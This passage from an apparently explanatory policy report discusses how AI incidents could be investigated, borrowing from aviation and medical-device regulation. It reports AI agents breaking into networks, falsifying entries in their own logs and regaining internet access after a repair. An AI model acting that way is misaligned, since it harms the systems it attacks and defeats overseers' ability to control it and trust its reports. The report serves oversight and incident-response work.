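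Not every country would need a full team, which makes cost less of an obstacle. The EU's accident regulation lets one national authority delegate an investigation to another. A European network of these authorities also organises training and peer reviews, and develops ways to share investigators and equipment.

The strongest arrangement would have providers analyse every serious incident and independent investigators take over the few from which there is most to learn. The provider's engineers could advise the investigators without deciding the causes, much as aviation regulators do now.

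The EU's aviation occurrence regulation requires each organisation to designate people who handle and analyse reports independently. A Signatory could adopt a similar safeguard without waiting for a new law, by assigning its causal analysis to staff who don't answer to the team that built or released the model.

### Confidential or published findings

People are more candid when their words cannot be used against them. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. They also cite research suggesting that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear lawsuits. For causal analysis, missing records are worse than a vague report, because nobody can later recover evidence the company never recorded. A published account of how an agent broke into a network could also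 help other attackers.

However, other companies cannot learn from a report they never see. Anthropic searched its own tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and eventually found four intrusions of its own. A confidential report would have prompted that search only if the AI Office had passed on a warning. Publication also lets outsiders challenge an explanation, as METR did when it reached a different view of why OpenAI's agents attacked.

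Aviation investigators deal with this conflict by publishing their findings while protecting many of the records behind them. *Regulation 996/2010 on the investigation and prevention of accidents and incidents*, an online guide, lists flight data, cockpit recordings, witnesses' identities and investigators' notes among the records reserved for safety investigation. An AI provider could publish the causes and remedies but withhold working attack code, private conversations and employees' names.

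Findings can also be shared without full publication. National aviation authorities exchange analyses through the European Central Repository within two months of receiving them, according to EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?*. Participants in a meeting described by The Future Society suggested a trusted body that would collect reports from AI companies and circulate anonymised lessons. However, so few companies build the most advanced models that readers could often guess which company was involved.

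Fear of liability would remain even if reports stayed confidential, because the AI Office, which receives them, can also impose fines. Wei and Heim write that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals often require opposite choices. Chatzipanagiotis therefore also wants to separate reporting from liability. A disclaimer, such as the one in the Code or on the European Commission's draft form for high-risk AI systems, only partly separates them.

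Aviation's protections mainly cover individual workers, so they are a weak argument for shielding AI companies from penalties. An airline must still correct the problem that a worker reports and answer to its regulator. The closest equivalent would protect AI engineers who speak openly to investigators. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture already include not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, but the Code does not commit their employers to treating honest mistakes leniently.

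### How far the analogy holds

An accident investigator can check whether an aircraft matched its certified design. If it did not, the likely explanation is a fault in manufacture or maintenance. Otherwise, the investigator looks at the design or how people used the aircraft. No regulator certifies the design of a language model, so an investigator has no approved standard of correct behaviour to compare the model with. The closest equivalent is the Model Report, which is the provider's own argument that the risks are acceptable.

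Some causes of device failure also have no counterpart in AI models. Model weights do not wear out, and an exact copy has no manufacturing defects, so many device codes would go unused. But all copies share the same flaws. A pump may break because of one bad part, whereas a model that misreads "4U" in one hospital will probably do so in others with similar documents. A single incident can therefore reveal more about other copies than a single device failure usually reveals about other devices.

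Aviation and device regulators have also had decades to learn how aircraft and medical devices fail. An AI provider, however, may replace a model after a few months, before enough incidents have occurred to estimate a failure rate. The next version may have different flaws, so the old model's failure rate may not apply to it.

Replays partly make up for this lack of history. Nobody can crash the same aircraft a hundred times, but a provider can run the same model on the same input as often as it likes, although an agent's surroundings are harder to restore. If an error occurs with probability p in each run, the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is:

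n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

n is 59 for an error that occurs in 5 percent of runs and about 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1 percent. Variable outputs thus make an investigation longer but not impossible.

A log can also be less trustworthy than a flight recorder, because an AI agent can falsify its own log. OpenAI's agents put false entries in some of their own transcripts. Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines that would help, including records that reveal tampering, limits on who can access those records, and a time-stamped history of changes to the model, its safeguards and its tools.

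The greatest difference may be that agents, unlike mechanical parts, can work around a repair. OpenAI's agents regained internet access the day after testing resumed on the rebuilt service. Investigating an agent is therefore more like explaining a pilot's decisions than examining a broken part. Aviation investigators have long experience with such decisions, but a pilot's explanation is probably more reliable than a model's account of its own reasoning.

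Wei and Heim doubt that the US system of voluntary aviation reporting would work for AI, because competition discourages AI companies from sharing information and AI's harms occur in many sectors. Labour unions help run some of the aviation programmes but barely exist in AI companies. When US railways copied the aviation system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

The practices most worth borrowing do not depend on certified designs or long histories. Signatories could separate observations from interpretation, state whether they have confirmed the cause, and save an unaltered copy of the model before changing it. They could also report how many runs could have produced the error, which is more informative for a model than the number of copies in use. Written replies to safety recommendations would work equally well for AI. Detailed lists of component failures and failure rates from older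 products are much less useful.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. Their proposals mainly concern who should report, to whom and with what protection, but some would also improve causal analysis. One is to collect near misses, which are far more common than serious harm. In a hospital study they cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. Another is to collect reports from several parties. In the insulin example, the hospital could explain why it still used the abbreviation, something the model's provider would not know.

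Vague requirements are risky because companies can exploit them. When a US road-safety regulator did not clearly specify which documents about safety defects carmakers had to provide, some gave misleading answers or denied that a problem concerned safety. One later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified. The Code does not define "root cause analysis", so a reluctant Signatory could evade that requirement in a similar way.

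The report template by Sidhu and colleagues is more specific. It has a field for what the system did, with an instruction to avoid causal explanations, and a separate section for suspected contributing factors. The reporter describes these factors and ticks categories such as data, model, user behaviour, organisational context and governance gaps. This would make it harder for a company to limit its analysis to the model's output. The reporter also marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The causal section has no similar label for marking a cause as confirmed, so the MIR is better in that respect.

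Sidhu and colleagues also describe a 2025 OECD framework that distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors and has categories such as overreliance on AI, intentional misuse and human error. These terms could become common in Europe, because the European Commission wants its incident monitoring under the AI Act to align with the OECD framework wherever possible. "Human error" would need careful handling, because it can end an investigation too early, as "pilot error" does in aviation.

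For AI agents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a framework based on research into human error. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, investigators look for system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as access to tools, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. Anthropic's intrusions fit these categories well. Training did not sufficiently reward stopping, the internet connection was open, and the model discounted evidence that its targets were real. The framework also specifies which logs and system information an investigator needs to test each factor, whereas item 5 of the Code requires only a description of whatever material is available.

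*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) bases reporting on the provider's safety argument instead of on harm. Providers would report any event that weakens a claim in their "national security case" for an AI system. In the earlier example of the alarm sent to an unread inbox, the provider would have to report the failure even if no agent had escaped. The causal account would then begin with the claim that had proved false, and the AI Office could compare that account directly with the Model Report. However, a provider could reduce its reporting by making vaguer claims.

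The proposals in The Future Society's account come from discussions among 36 experts from 12 countries and do not represent a consensus. One proposal is that companies should look for root causes in both the model's behaviour and their own operations, and report them with corrective actions that would prevent a repeat. This would settle the dispute over the scope of item 8. Another is to add standard codes for AI to existing reporting systems, such as those in public health. A hospital's ordinary report of an insulin overdose could then reveal a pattern that the model's provider had never seen.

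Part of the explanation may still be missing if the company that built the product does not share what it knows. The Future Society notes that confidentiality clauses often prevent developers and their customers from seeing each other's data, so neither can tell whether a fault began in the model or in the product around it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the law requires companies that provide AI systems to investigate incidents, but no specific rule requires them to report the results.
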